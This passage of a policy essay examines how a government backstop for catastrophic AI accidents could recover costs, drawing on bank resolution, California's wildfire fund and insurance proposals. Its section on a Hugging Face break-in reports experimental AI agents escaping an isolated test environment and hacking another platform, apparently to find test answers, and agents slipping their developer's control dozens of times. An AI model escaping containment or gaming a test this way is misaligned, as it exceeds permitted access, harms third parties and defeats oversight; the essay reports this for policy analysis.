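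The state would therefore have a financial reason to leave the model running, so a safety regulator with no responsibility for recovering the money should decide whether it keeps running. That regulator should also approve the buyer, which would need the staff to operate the models and the security to prevent their theft. At a minimum, the buyer should pass the audit that the old developer skipped. Few companies could meet these requirements, and most of them would probably be the old developer's competitors, so the state might have to accept a lower price or a more concentrated industry.

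Planning could make a safe handover more likely. The largest American banks must write resolution plans, and regulators can restrict a bank's growth or make it sell businesses if it does not fix serious weaknesses in its plan. A developer's plan could explain how to shut down each model, which employees a new owner would need and which customers, such as hospitals, could not lose the service overnight. Regulators could then make the developer rehearse the handover.

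### Where victims rank

Under Title II's order of payment, people with accident claims would be general creditors, ranking equally with ordinary lenders and behind the United States. This would do them little harm under a pay-first rule if the backstop covered all losses from the accident, because the state would already have paid them.

If the state's recourse claim ranked ahead of victims' claims, victims of a larger accident could receive nothing more after the state has paid. In the earlier case of a $25bn accident, they would still be $5bn short at that point, and the state would take the developer's entire $8bn. The existing rules might not give the state's claim this priority, because the Code of Federal Regulations defines money owed to the United States in terms of particular kinds of funding. An AI law should remove the doubt by ranking victims ahead of the state.

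It could also rank both ahead of lenders. Unlike an accident victim, a lender can investigate the developer, charge interest for the risk or refuse to lend.

The "no creditor worse off" rule limits how far a state can change the ranking of creditors through resolution alone. Suppose the developer in the $15bn accident also owes $6bn to lenders who rank equally with the state in ordinary bankruptcy. A liquidation that raised $4bn would pay 20 cents on the dollar, so the lenders would receive $1.2bn. Resolution must give them at least that much, even if the state has first claim on the rest.

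| | Liquidation, equal ranking | Working sale, equal ranking | Working sale, state first above the lenders' minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $4bn | $8bn | $8bn |
| Lenders receive | $1.2bn | $2.4bn | $1.2bn |
| State recovers | $2.8bn | $5.6bn | $6.8bn |
| State's final cost | $11.2bn | $8.4bn | $7.2bn |

If the law also ranked accident claims ahead of lenders in ordinary bankruptcy, the lenders' minimum would fall to zero and the state could recover the full $8bn. For the same reason, the EU ranks depositors above bondholders in liquidation as well as in resolution. The change should apply only to new loans, since existing lenders set their interest rates under the old ranking.

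### Debt that absorbs losses

Resolution works best when the firm has enough investors who can bear its losses. American regulators therefore make the parents of the largest banks issue long-term unsecured debt, and limit how much of it other large banks can hold, so that one failure does not spread. EU rules require many groups with more than €100bn of assets to have capital and suitable debt equal to at least 13.5% of their risk-adjusted assets. The amount must generally be enough to absorb the bank's losses and then rebuild its capital.

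The idea needs some changes for AI. When a bank's loans go bad, cancelling its bonds offsets the loss. But an AI accident creates a new debt to the victims, and cancelling the developer's bonds produces no money to pay it. Cancelling the bonds helps victims only if the developer still has assets that the bondholders would otherwise have shared.

The developer could therefore issue $6bn of bonds that rank behind accident claims and keep the proceeds in safe assets such as government debt. If it instead spent the money training a model that the accident made worthless, the bonds would add nothing to the state's recovery. The table assumes that the developer has no other debts.

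| | State's final cost without bonds | State's final cost with $6bn of bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Sale as a working business for $8bn | $6bn | $0 |
| Liquidation for $4bn | $10bn | $4bn |

The bonds would cost the developer $300m a year if investors demanded 9% interest and the safe assets earned 4%. With a 2% yearly chance of an accident after a skipped audit, the bonds would save the state an average of only $120m a year. Investors would charge more than the average loss because they dislike the risk of losing everything at once.

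Part of that cost might be worth paying to have bondholders watch the developer. The state seeks recourse only after a breach, so the bondholders' money would be at much less risk if the developer passed its audits. The bond contract could raise the interest rate by two percentage points whenever the developer missed an audit. The developer would then pay an extra $120m a year even if no accident happened, which is more than the $100m cost of the audit.

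It would be cheaper to make the developer's existing kinds of long-term debt rank behind accident claims. For the developer with $6bn of loans, this would shift $2.4bn of the proceeds of a working sale from the lenders to the state. At a 2% yearly chance of an accident, the lenders' expected loss would be $48m a year. They would probably charge somewhat more than that, but the developer would not have to borrow billions that it could not use.

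Neither option would do much for the start-up with $1bn. It would need to issue $13bn of bonds to cover the state's whole shortfall, at a net cost of $650m a year on the same terms, and investors would be unlikely to lend it the money. A smaller requirement, based on how much harm a developer's models could do, would keep more start-ups in business but leave the state to pay most of the shortfall.

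## California's wildfire fund, from 2019

California combines several of these tools for fires started by power lines. A fund covers much of the cost of a very large fire, and the state later decides how much the electricity company responsible must repay. That amount depends on how the company behaved and whether it held a valid safety certificate when the fire started.

### Strict liability and a bankruptcy

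Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, California utilities must pay for property damage caused by their equipment even if they took all reasonable care. UCLA School of Law (2026) cites a court decision from 2000 that applies the doctrine to any physical injury to land or buildings caused by a public improvement. Wildfire victims can therefore recover property losses without proving that anyone was careless, whereas victims of an AI accident might have to prove carelessness.

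Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) is California's largest utility. Its equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 84 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings. The company filed for bankruptcy on 29 January 2019 (PG&E, 2026). It agreed to pay a combined $24.5bn in wildfire settlements (Symon, 2021, *CPUC Fines PG&E $125 Million for Starting 2019 Sonoma Kincade Fire*).

Utilities also had no guarantee that they could pass such costs on to customers. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) controls their prices, and PG&E warns its investors that the CPUC may not let it recover the costs through those prices, even when the company is liable without fault.

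Lawmakers responded in July 2019 by passing AB 1054, which created the California Wildfire Fund. They meant the fund to provide extra insurance for ten years while utilities made their equipment safer, according to a California Senate analysis.

### Paying first and reviewing later

The fund was designed to pay about $21bn in claims. Its money comes from the shareholders of the three big private utilities, who had contributed $9.6bn by June 2026, and from a surcharge on electricity bills that raises about $900m a year. CPUC's *Decision Adopting Timing and Amount of 2026 Wildfire Fund Non-Bypassable Charge* (2025) set the 2026 rate, which adds about $3 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 500 kilowatt-hours.

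The fund's oversight body, the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), describes how claims proceed:

1. The utility settles with the victims and bears the first $1bn of claims in a year, itself or through its insurance.
2. The fund reimburses the utility for the rest, after checking that it used reasonable business judgment in settling them.
3. The utility asks the CPUC to decide how much of the cost was "just and reasonable".
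4. If the CPUC rejects some of the cost because the utility was imprudent, the utility repays that part to the fund, up to a cap. PG&E (2025) says that it would have six months to do so after a final decision.

The cap was part of a bargain. According to Nossaman's *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund*, the utilities could have declined to contribute. The fund would then only have lent them money for their bills, and they would have had to repay all of it, however careful they had been.

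Victims claim against the utility, not the fund, so a utility's bankruptcy can still delay their payment. PG&E was in bankruptcy when its equipment started the Kincade Fire in October 2019, and the fund can pay at most 40% of any claim from that fire. An AI backstop with the same limit would pay only $5.6bn of the state's $14bn after an accident at an insolvent developer, which is when victims would most need the full amount.

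### What a certificate is worth

California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety issues the safety certificates. To get one under the California Legislature's *AB 1054* (2019), a utility must have an approved wildfire prevention plan, a safety committee on its board and a pay structure that gives executives a reason to put safety first. It must also document that it is carrying out the plan, as PG&E does in regular reports to the agency. Most of these conditions concern planning and management, so a utility can meet them while some of its power lines are in poor repair.

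A utility without a valid certificate must show the CPUC that it acted reasonably. If the utility has one, the CPUC presumes that it did unless another party to the case raises a "serious doubt", which the utility must then dispel.

The certificate also limits what an imprudent utility repays. PolicyRisk's *California SB 254* summarises the formula for recent fires, which can be written as

*R* = min(*D*, 0.2*E* − *P*).

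Here *R* is the repayment, *D* the costs the CPUC rejects and *P* the utility's earlier repayments. *E* is the shareholders' stake in the power lines and related equipment on which the CPUC lets the utility earn a return. If *E* is $20bn and the CPUC rejects $6bn of costs, the utility repays $4bn. While that repayment counted against the cap, the utility would owe nothing for a second fire, however careless it had been.

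According to the California Wildfire Fund, the cap does not apply in two situations: when the utility had no valid certificate at the time of the fire, and when the fund's administrator finds that the utility acted with "conscious or willful disregard of the rights and safety of others".

### The first review

In July 2021 a tree touched a PG&E power line and started the Dixie Fire, which burned 960,000 acres and destroyed 1,311 structures. PG&E puts its liability at $2.15bn. Paying the first $1bn of claims took almost three years, and the council expects the last settlements about five and a half years after the fire. By 30 June 2026 the fund had reimbursed PG&E for $1.13bn of claims from the Dixie and Kincade fires together.

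In November 2025, PG&E asked the CPUC to review both fires, the first such case for a utility with a valid certificate. PG&E argued in its application that the CPUC may count a failing against it only if the failing has a clear causal link to the start of the fire, and that the CPUC can also allow for wind, heat and dry air that made the damage worse. If the CPUC accepts this reading, California's recourse has its own causal-link rule, and the regulator can divide the cost instead of making the utility repay all or nothing.

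A decision proposed on 13 November 2026 would let PG&E recover costs from both fires, according to CPUC's *New Filings* (2026). The proposal was still open to public comment, so seven years after the fund began, no utility had been required to repay it. It is unclear whether the safety agency has ever refused a certificate.

The CPUC can also impose penalties without waiting for this review. It had already penalised PG&E $125m for violations connected with the Kincade Fire. According to the CPUC, shareholders paid $40m of this to the state and $85m towards removing abandoned transmission equipment.

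### The fire that could empty the fund

The Eaton Fire began near Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed 9,400 structures. Fire officials later concluded that equipment belonging to the utility Southern California Edison had started it, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026).

Estimates of the insured losses from the Eaton Fire range from $7bn to $22.8bn. After PG&E's claims, the fund had a little under $20bn of its original capacity left. Insurers that have compensated their customers can claim the money from Edison, and two such claims settled for an average of 55 cents on the dollar, so the final bill may be lower than the estimates. But it will also include uninsured losses. The fund had paid nothing for the fire by June 2026, and its administrator could not say whether the money would last. If the fund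 runs out, Edison will owe the remaining claims itself, and its victims will depend on its solvency, as PG&E's did in 2019.

Edison has tried to settle quickly. By July 2026 its direct-payment programme had offered more than $743m and paid more than $314m, and an offer took about 35 days on average, according to Insurance Journal's *California Utility Has Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026). But Dixon (2026) reported in *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* that only a fraction of survivors had used it by October. Stone (2026), who interviewed more than two dozen survivors in November for *What Eaton Fire survivors need to know*, found that many were still comparing their offers with what a lawsuit might bring. Victims might also hesitate over a fast offer from an AI developer. If the state promised to pay whatever a court later awarded, it could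 make a partial payment at once without asking victims to give up their claims.

The legislature passed SB 254 in September 2025 because the fund could run out. The law closed the original account to new fires and authorised a new one of about $18bn. Customers would pay $9bn of this between 2036 and 2045. Utilities would pay $5.1bn in yearly instalments from 2029, and up to $3.9bn more if the new account were likely to run out. The new account held no money in mid-2026, and it will lapse unless the administrator activates it by the end of 2028.

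The council expects that if the CPUC finds Edison imprudent, any repayment for the Eaton Fire will go into the new account, where it would help victims of later fires. If an AI law ranked victims ahead of the state, any repayment would go first to victims of the original accident.

SB 254 also addressed investors who buy insurers' claims. According to Nossaman's *California's Ambitious New Bill Overhauls the State's Approach to Wildfires*, the bill's sponsors believed that hedge funds and private equity firms were making settlements more expensive. An insurer must now give the utility 30 days to settle on the same terms before selling its claim to someone else. A state that paid insurers' claims after an AI accident would want the same chance to settle first.

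Even $18bn may be too little. The fund's administrator, the California Earthquake Authority, estimated in *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026) that a fund would need $36bn to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years. The study proposed changes to utilities' liability and a faster way to pay survivors, but the legislature did not agree on reforms in 2026. PG&E then postponed about $2bn of investment (Vacar and Rasmus, 2026, *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*). In October its chief executive was still pressing for a change in the law and called the company's credit rating "a major issue that must be solved" (DiGangi, 2026, *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says*).

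### Safety and who pays for it

The argument for certification is that it rewards utilities for preventing fires. A utility that might have to repay billions without a certificate has good reason to carry out its safety plan. PG&E's *Kincade and Dixie AB 1054 Wildfire Cost Review and Recovery* (2026) gives the CPUC evidence of the work the company did between 2019 and 2021, including the miles of power line it strengthened. But PG&E had just gone bankrupt over wildfires and would probably have done some of this work anyway.

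Critics reply that the certificate is too easy to get. *California grants ‘safety’ certificate to PG&E* (2022), from the environmental campaign group EWG, attacked the decision to certify PG&E a few months after the Dixie Fire. The agency itself had said that PG&E "has additional work to complete". The criticism of the standard is fair, but EWG was wrong to suggest that the new certificate cleared the way for PG&E to recover the cost of the previous summer's fires. The cap depends on the certificate a utility holds on the day a fire starts.

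Fire losses cannot settle the argument because they depend so much on weather and location. A careless utility in a remote forest may cause less damage than a careful one beside a suburb. The Dixie Fire burned almost 70 times as much land as the Eaton Fire, but the Eaton Fire destroyed seven times as many structures.

The suspected cause of the Eaton Fire is more troubling. In 2021, the penalty for the Kincade Fire made PG&E's shareholders pay to remove abandoned transmission equipment. Just over three years later, the leading explanation for the Eaton Fire was an idle transmission line in another utility's territory. A good certification system would check every company for a weakness as soon as an accident at one of them exposed it. For AI, this would mean adding the weakness to every developer's audit.

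The complaint about costs has stronger evidence. In the review of the two fires, PG&E asked for about $1.59bn that neither the fund nor insurance had covered, according to CPUC (2025). If the CPUC agrees, customers will pay this on top of the surcharge for the fund. Edison settled $1.1bn of Eaton claims by the end of 2025, which reduced its profits by only $9m, according to Intelligent Insurer's *SoCal Edison books first $1.1bn in Eaton settlements* (2026). The average PG&E customer already pays $41 a month towards wildfire costs of all kinds, according to NTD's *California Wildfires Drive Up Monthly Utility Bills, Report Says* (2026).

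Some of this results from strict liability. If a utility must pay for a fire it could not have prevented, spreading the cost among everyone who uses the power lines is reasonable. Spreading the cost is harder to justify when the utility was careless but the CPUC presumed it had acted reasonably. Lawmakers have moved some costs back to shareholders. SB 254, for instance, stops utilities from profiting on $6bn of fire-prevention work, according to CalMatters' *Add $18 billion to California wildfire recovery fund*.

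### A capped repayment for the developer

Suppose the AI backstop copied California's rules but set the cap at 20% of a developer's net assets. The developer in the running example has net assets of $8bn, so its cap would be $1.6bn. The state pays $14bn in every column of the table, and the victims receive their full $15bn.

| | Valid certificate, careful | Valid certificate, careless | Careless with no certificate, or wilful disregard |
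|---|---|---|---|
| Developer repays | $0 | $1.6bn | Up to $8bn |
| State's final cost | $14bn | $12.4bn | At least $6bn |

If the developer must pass the yearly audit to get a certificate, it would still pay up to $160m a year for the audit, as it would under full recourse.

The cap weakens the incentive to take any precaution that the certificate does not require. For example, another safeguard might lower the developer's risk from 1% a year, the level after an audit, to 0.5%, which would be worth $75m a year to society. Without a cap, a developer that carelessly left it out would face an expected repayment of $80m a year (1% of $8bn). With the cap, it would face $16m. If the safeguard cost $50m a year, a certified developer would go without it. The formula for caps on recourse against drivers implies that a $1.6bn cap gives enough incentive only for safeguards that remove up to about 11%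 of the risk.

The exception for wilful disregard could restore the larger penalty if the developer knew about the danger. The state would have to prove that knowledge from the developer's own records, so the law should require developers to keep their internal safety warnings and hand them over after an accident. It should also let officials suspend a certificate during the year. Otherwise a developer could pass its audit in January, switch off an expensive safeguard in March and still benefit from the cap in June, unless the state could prove wilful disregard.

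A cap based on net assets would be less reliable than California's. The CPUC tracks what each utility has invested in its power lines, and the fund publishes each utility's cap, so investors know the most they could lose. Accountants could reasonably disagree about what an AI developer's models are worth. Regulators could base the cap on the assets of the whole corporate group, as shown in accounts published before the accident. This would limit such disputes and stop developers from lowering the cap by moving assets into related companies.

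### Customers who cannot leave

About 11.5 million customers pay the California fund's surcharge on their electricity bills, and few could avoid it by changing supplier. The fund depends on this advantage, which no AI backstop would have. An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival, perhaps one in another country, or run a freely available model on their own computers. If the state added a large surcharge to the price of covered models, some customers would move to models outside the scheme, leaving fewer to pay for the fund.

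Price regulation also lets California decide who bears a penalty. The utilities' contributions come from shareholders because the CPUC does not allow the utilities to raise electricity prices to recover the money. No regulator sets the price of AI models, so a developer could try to pass a penalty on to its customers. Competition would give some protection, because a developer that alone had to repay $1.6bn would lose customers if it raised its prices. But if every developer had to pay a levy, as in an insurers' guaranty fund, they could all raise their prices.

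The difference matters most for borrowing. If claims arrive faster than the fund's income, California can issue bonds and repay them from future surcharges. Investors can be fairly confident that Californians will still buy electricity through the same power lines in 2045, but much less confident that today's AI developers will still have customers then.

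## Proposals for an AI backstop, from 2024

An AI backstop exists only in proposals, and no government appears to reinsure AI developers against extreme losses as of December 2026. China has perhaps come closest. In March 2026 four of its agencies called for a national risk reserve to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies, starting in three regions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A state-controlled Chinese insurer already sells cover for generative AI, but for claims such as copyright infringement rather than extreme losses.

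The American and British terrorism backstops can cover some cyberattacks, so they might pay if terrorists used AI to attack a company, but they would not pay for a developer's ordinary accidents. As of September 2026, Congress had still not renewed the American scheme, as Hemenway (2026) reported in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*.

### Who would pay, and on what terms

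In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed liability rules modelled on those for nuclear power. Even a developer that had taken every reasonable care would be liable for any "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable, and developers would have to buy insurance. Their liability would be capped, because Trout doubted that a cap far above, say, $200bn would make them any more careful.

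Under Trout's proposal, developers would lose most of their defences against victims, although they could still argue that victims had failed to limit their own losses. Trout did not discuss the insurer's defences against the developer, so an insurer might still refuse to pay because the developer had missed an audit.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposed that the state insure developers directly. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Officials would set the fee by asking experts, including the developers, how likely various disasters were.

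A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that were more common than respondents had predicted. If 30% of experts thought a disaster likely, but the group had expected only 10% to think so, that answer would score well. In theory, respondents score best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do the same. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the state could ignore each developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

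The fee would reward only precautions that experts knew about. If a developer switched off a safeguard after the survey, its fee would not rise before the next survey. Trout proposed fines for developers that colluded on their answers, but no way to recover money from a developer that broke a safety rule and caused a disaster.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making developers pay for catastrophes in advance, through punitive damages for smaller accidents. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care about further harm. Suppose that for every 100 accidents of one kind that do $50m of harm, one does $500bn. Each small accident would then carry punitive damages of about $5bn, its share of the damages that nobody could collect after the catastrophe.

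Trout objected that courts would have to guess at that ratio, and that the US Constitution might not allow such awards. A backstop would also have to exclude punitive damages, because they would not deter a developer that could pass them on to the state.

Investors could provide some of the money. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposed catastrophe bonds tied to safety standards. Buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The money sits in a trust from the start, so victims would not depend on anyone's solvency. But if the contract returned the money to investors whenever the developer missed an audit, victims would lose that protection, just as they do when a reinsurer refuses to pay because of a breach.

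*Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines several of these ideas. Developers would insure one another through a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If a developer went bankrupt, the rest of the industry would owe whatever it could not pay. The state would cover losses above that, and could require security measures and openness in return. It could also help insurers set prices by sharing summary scores from classified tests of AI models. The outline has no rule for a developer that breaks the state's requirements.

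In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) argues that a mutual would enforce standards because its members' money would be at stake. A mutual might expel a careless member, and it would then need a rule on who pays for harm from models that member had already released.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop but wait for better data on losses before activating it. The backstop's three layers would follow those of the Price-Anderson Act, with the state paying last. CSIS stresses the need to define a qualifying catastrophe in advance, but does not address breach either.

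### The warning from cyber insurance

These proposals assume that insurers, or a state acting like one, can tell careful developers from careless ones. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that they can, because insurers mostly failed to do so in cybersecurity.

Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers had little idea how often they happened. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They assessed customers mainly through questionnaires, which often failed to show how a company had set up its defences, and avoided tougher checks for fear of losing business. Premiums usually depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company with better security often paid no less.

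Trout replies that insurers would probably have to pool their money to cover catastrophic AI risks, which would end the competition that kept checks weak in cyber insurance. They could also study each developer closely, because they would have only a few to insure and enormous sums at stake. In later work, Trout adds that a mandate aimed at catastrophes would make it too expensive for an insurer to wait and see.

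CSIS concludes from the same history that better checks should come first. It wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Weil has warned that developers might shop around for a lenient verifier, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS answers that public licences and bans on verifiers owning shares in the developer would reduce this risk. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS research, so CSIS's optimism deserves some caution.

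Better data would help under any of these plans. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes requiring insurers to estimate the cost of severe AI accidents, as the American government already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The estimates would help the state decide how large a backstop to offer, but not whether a particular developer had kept its promises.

Other scholars think the market will solve the problem without a backstop. CSIS reports that Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, and replies that a backstop would cost nothing if they were right. But even a backstop that never paid out could do harm by making developers or their investors less careful.

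### Insurers' exclusions

Many American insurers are preparing to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced three optional AI exclusions in January 2026. Verisk describes one of them, CG 40 47, as removing cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other injuries arising from generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

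More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and state regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of these requests. Insurers may not use the exclusions even if they are approved. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to do so. RAND researchers read insurers' filings and found that most insurers took no position on AI (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). Victims may therefore not learn whether a policy covers them until they file a claim.

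AI exclusions in insurance policies could hurt victims even if the developer has cover. Suppose an accident causes $15bn of damage, and a court holds the developer liable for a third and its business customers liable for the rest. If the customers' policies exclude AI, victims would have to collect the remaining $10bn from the customers' own assets.

The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. To reach the developer's backstop, victims would have to allege that AI caused the harm, but under this exclusion that allegation could cancel the customer's insurance. Paying victims' whole loss first, as British insurers must for self-driving cars, would prevent this.

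Primary cover for the developer is also scarce. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300m of insurance for AI risks in October 2025, compared with the $1bn in the running example. If a developer could buy no more than that, the state would have to start paying at $300m or leave losses between $300m and $1bn uninsured.

### The law behind a victim's claim

A backstop would pay victims only if they had a valid claim against the developer, and a business customer's claim may depend on its contract. OpenAI's standard terms generally limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under such terms, a hospital that paid $2m in that period and lost $50m could claim only $2m, and a backstop would owe no more than that. The terms do not bind people who have no contract with the developer, but those people usually have to prove that someone was careless.

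The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but formally withdrew it in July 2025. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to treat software, including AI, as a product. CSIS expects little from the change because the original directive produced few successful claims. British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so an injured person must normally prove negligence.

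American states have concentrated on reporting and outside checks. The table shows how far the main measures have got.

| Measure | Status | What it offers victims |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force, with rules for high-risk systems delayed until December 2027 and August 2028 | Safety duties and fines |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Nothing |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Revised in 2024 | Claims for defective software |
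| California's SB 53 | Enacted in 2025 | Safety reports, with penalties of at most $1m for major incidents |
| Illinois's AI law | Signed in July 2026 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Connecticut's verification pilot | Enacted, starting in July 2027 | Independent checks that courts must take into account |
| Great American AI Act | Draft in Congress | Regular independent checks, with fines of up to $1m a day for each violation |

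The draft federal fines are large enough to matter. A developer that skipped its audit would owe $150m after 150 days, which equals the audit's yearly value to society.

Independent checks could also make it harder for victims to claim. An Ohio bill would presume that a developer was not liable for the kinds of harm that a licensed organisation had checked for. Victims could overcome this presumption only with strong evidence of intentional misconduct, false statements to the checkers or concealment of later risks. They might therefore have a claim if a verified developer had lied to the checkers, but not if it had made an innocent mistake, in which case the backstop would owe them nothing.

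Strict liability would avoid that problem. In an abstract that LexBlog published, Mark Geistfeld objects that strict liability would make people pay twice for insurance. Many victims already have health cover, for example, and companies would pass the cost of their liability insurance on to customers. The state could limit this duplication by refusing to reimburse victims' insurers.

### A break-in at Hugging Face

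A recent case gives some idea of the evidence a claims body would need. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental AI agents when some of them escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

California sued OpenAI that November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

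Suppose a backstop had covered OpenAI, and a claims body had to decide whether the company had broken a safety condition. A rule that test agents must never reach the open internet would be easy to apply, since OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents got past its controls. A duty to monitor tests "adequately" would be much harder to apply. California alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and investigators would need the company's internal records to test that allegation.

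A developer's records might be hard to get. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A state that provided cover could avoid such disputes by making access to records one of its terms.

The cause of the Hugging Face break-in was unusually clear. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the intruder five days later. If OpenAI had not done so, Hugging Face might have struggled to show whose agents had broken in. Developers should therefore have to keep logs that can match their agents to an attack.

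The agents were also running experimental models. The earlier proposal to base cover on a model's release date would exclude harm from unreleased models, so cover should begin when the developer first tests a model.

The size of the loss is less certain. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, but Hugging Face said the intruder accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Access to a dataset might cost its owner nothing, or a great deal if the data included trade secrets. A claims body would also have to decide whether to pay for investigating the attack and improving security afterwards. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100m worth of computing power, but this was to strengthen the wider community's defences, so the figure does not measure Hugging Face's own losses.

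In the running example, the primary insurer covers the first $1bn of losses, so the state would have paid nothing towards even a $100m loss. The case is therefore no evidence of how a backstop would work in a catastrophe.

California's suit would not replace a compensation scheme either. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with the return of improperly obtained money and any profits from the alleged conduct. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times. If a court found that each defendant committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000.

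### When honesty is expensive

California also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Whether or not that is true, a badly designed backstop could give any developer a strong reason to hide its mistakes.

Suppose the developer in the running example passes its audit, then secretly switches off a safeguard, and a $15bn accident follows. If it admits what it did, it owes the state everything it has, $8bn. If it keeps quiet and has an even chance of getting away with it, it expects to lose only $4bn. A heavier fine for concealment would not deter it, because it has no more money to lose.

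The state could instead accept $3.5bn from a developer that confessed promptly, which would make confessing the developer's better option. The state would collect slightly less on average than from an investigation with an even chance of success, but it would learn what went wrong and could warn other developers. If managers who hide a breach faced criminal penalties, the state could offer a smaller discount.

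A developer that reports its own breach before an accident should face an even smaller penalty. Pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of near-miss reports to an American aviation database every year, partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. CSIS wants a similar database for AI. CSIS would also keep reports of severe incidents out of lawsuits, but victims might need those reports to prove that a developer was careless. Unless the developer is strictly liable, its reports should be allowed in lawsuits once somebody gets hurt.

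Developers might also avoid creating evidence. Schwarcz and Wolff found that the lawyers cyber insurers supplied to oversee investigations sometimes wanted no record of which safeguards a company had. A backstop law could make record-keeping a condition of cover and presume a breach when important records are missing, with the developer rather than its victims bearing the consequences.

### Claims that are small, foreign or hard to trace

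An AI accident could harm many people slightly. If $15bn of losses fell equally on 30 million people, each would lose $500. Few would hire a lawyer over that sum, and if handling each claim cost $100, administration would add $3bn. The state could keep costs down by paying standard amounts through banks or other companies that already know who the victims are.

If only one person in ten claimed, the payout would be $1.5bn. The primary insurer would pay $1bn and the state $500m, so the state could recover only $500m from a developer in breach. At a 2% yearly chance of an accident, the developer would expect to lose $10m a year by skipping its audit, instead of $160m. To keep the incentive to complete the audit, the law could base recourse on an estimate of the total harm and put the unclaimed money towards later victims.

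Models with published weights present a different problem, because the developer cannot recall them. Anyone can copy them, remove their safeguards and keep using them after the developer has lost its cover or gone bankrupt. Suppose such a model creates a 0.5% chance each year, for ten years, of an accident that costs the state $14bn. The state's expected cost is $70m a year, or $700m in all. If the state charged yearly premiums and the developer failed after two years, it would have collected only $140m. The state should therefore charge the full premium at release, and require the audit before then.

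Foreign developers may have no assets that a court can reach. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers the Paris Convention on nuclear liability as a precedent for sharing the resulting costs between countries. The convention provides compensation in three layers, with at least €700m from private insurance, €500m from the state concerned and €300m from the member states together. The total of €1.5bn would cover only a small part of a $15bn accident.

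Another method is to copy shipping, where almost every major oil port requires tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. A government could similarly forbid cloud companies to host uninsured foreign models. It could not easily stop people from downloading a model and running it themselves, so it would still need a fund for victims of uninsured developers.

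### One accident or a thousand

How much the backstop pays depends on what counts as one accident. Suppose a faulty model does $25m of harm at each of 1,000 companies, or $25bn in total. If this is one accident, the primary insurer pays $1bn, the state pays $19bn and victims are $5bn short. If it is 1,000 separate accidents, none reaches the $1bn at which the state starts to pay, so the insurer owes the full $25bn and probably fails.

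Legislators should decide in advance how to count accidents, because a dispute could take years. The drug company Merck and its insurers did not settle their dispute over about $1.4bn of losses from a 2017 cyberattack until January 2024. The insurers had argued that the losses fell under an exclusion for acts of war. For AI, the simplest rule would count all harm from the same defect as one accident. That would protect the insurer but make a large accident more likely to exceed the state's limit.

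The limit may not hold in practice. Trout argues that a government cannot credibly promise to withhold help after a disaster. But any help above the limit would depend on legislators and might come late, so victims would still need a fair rule for dividing the first $20bn. A larger fund could not solve the problem for the worst disasters either, because they might leave no functioning government to pay.

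### A complete claim

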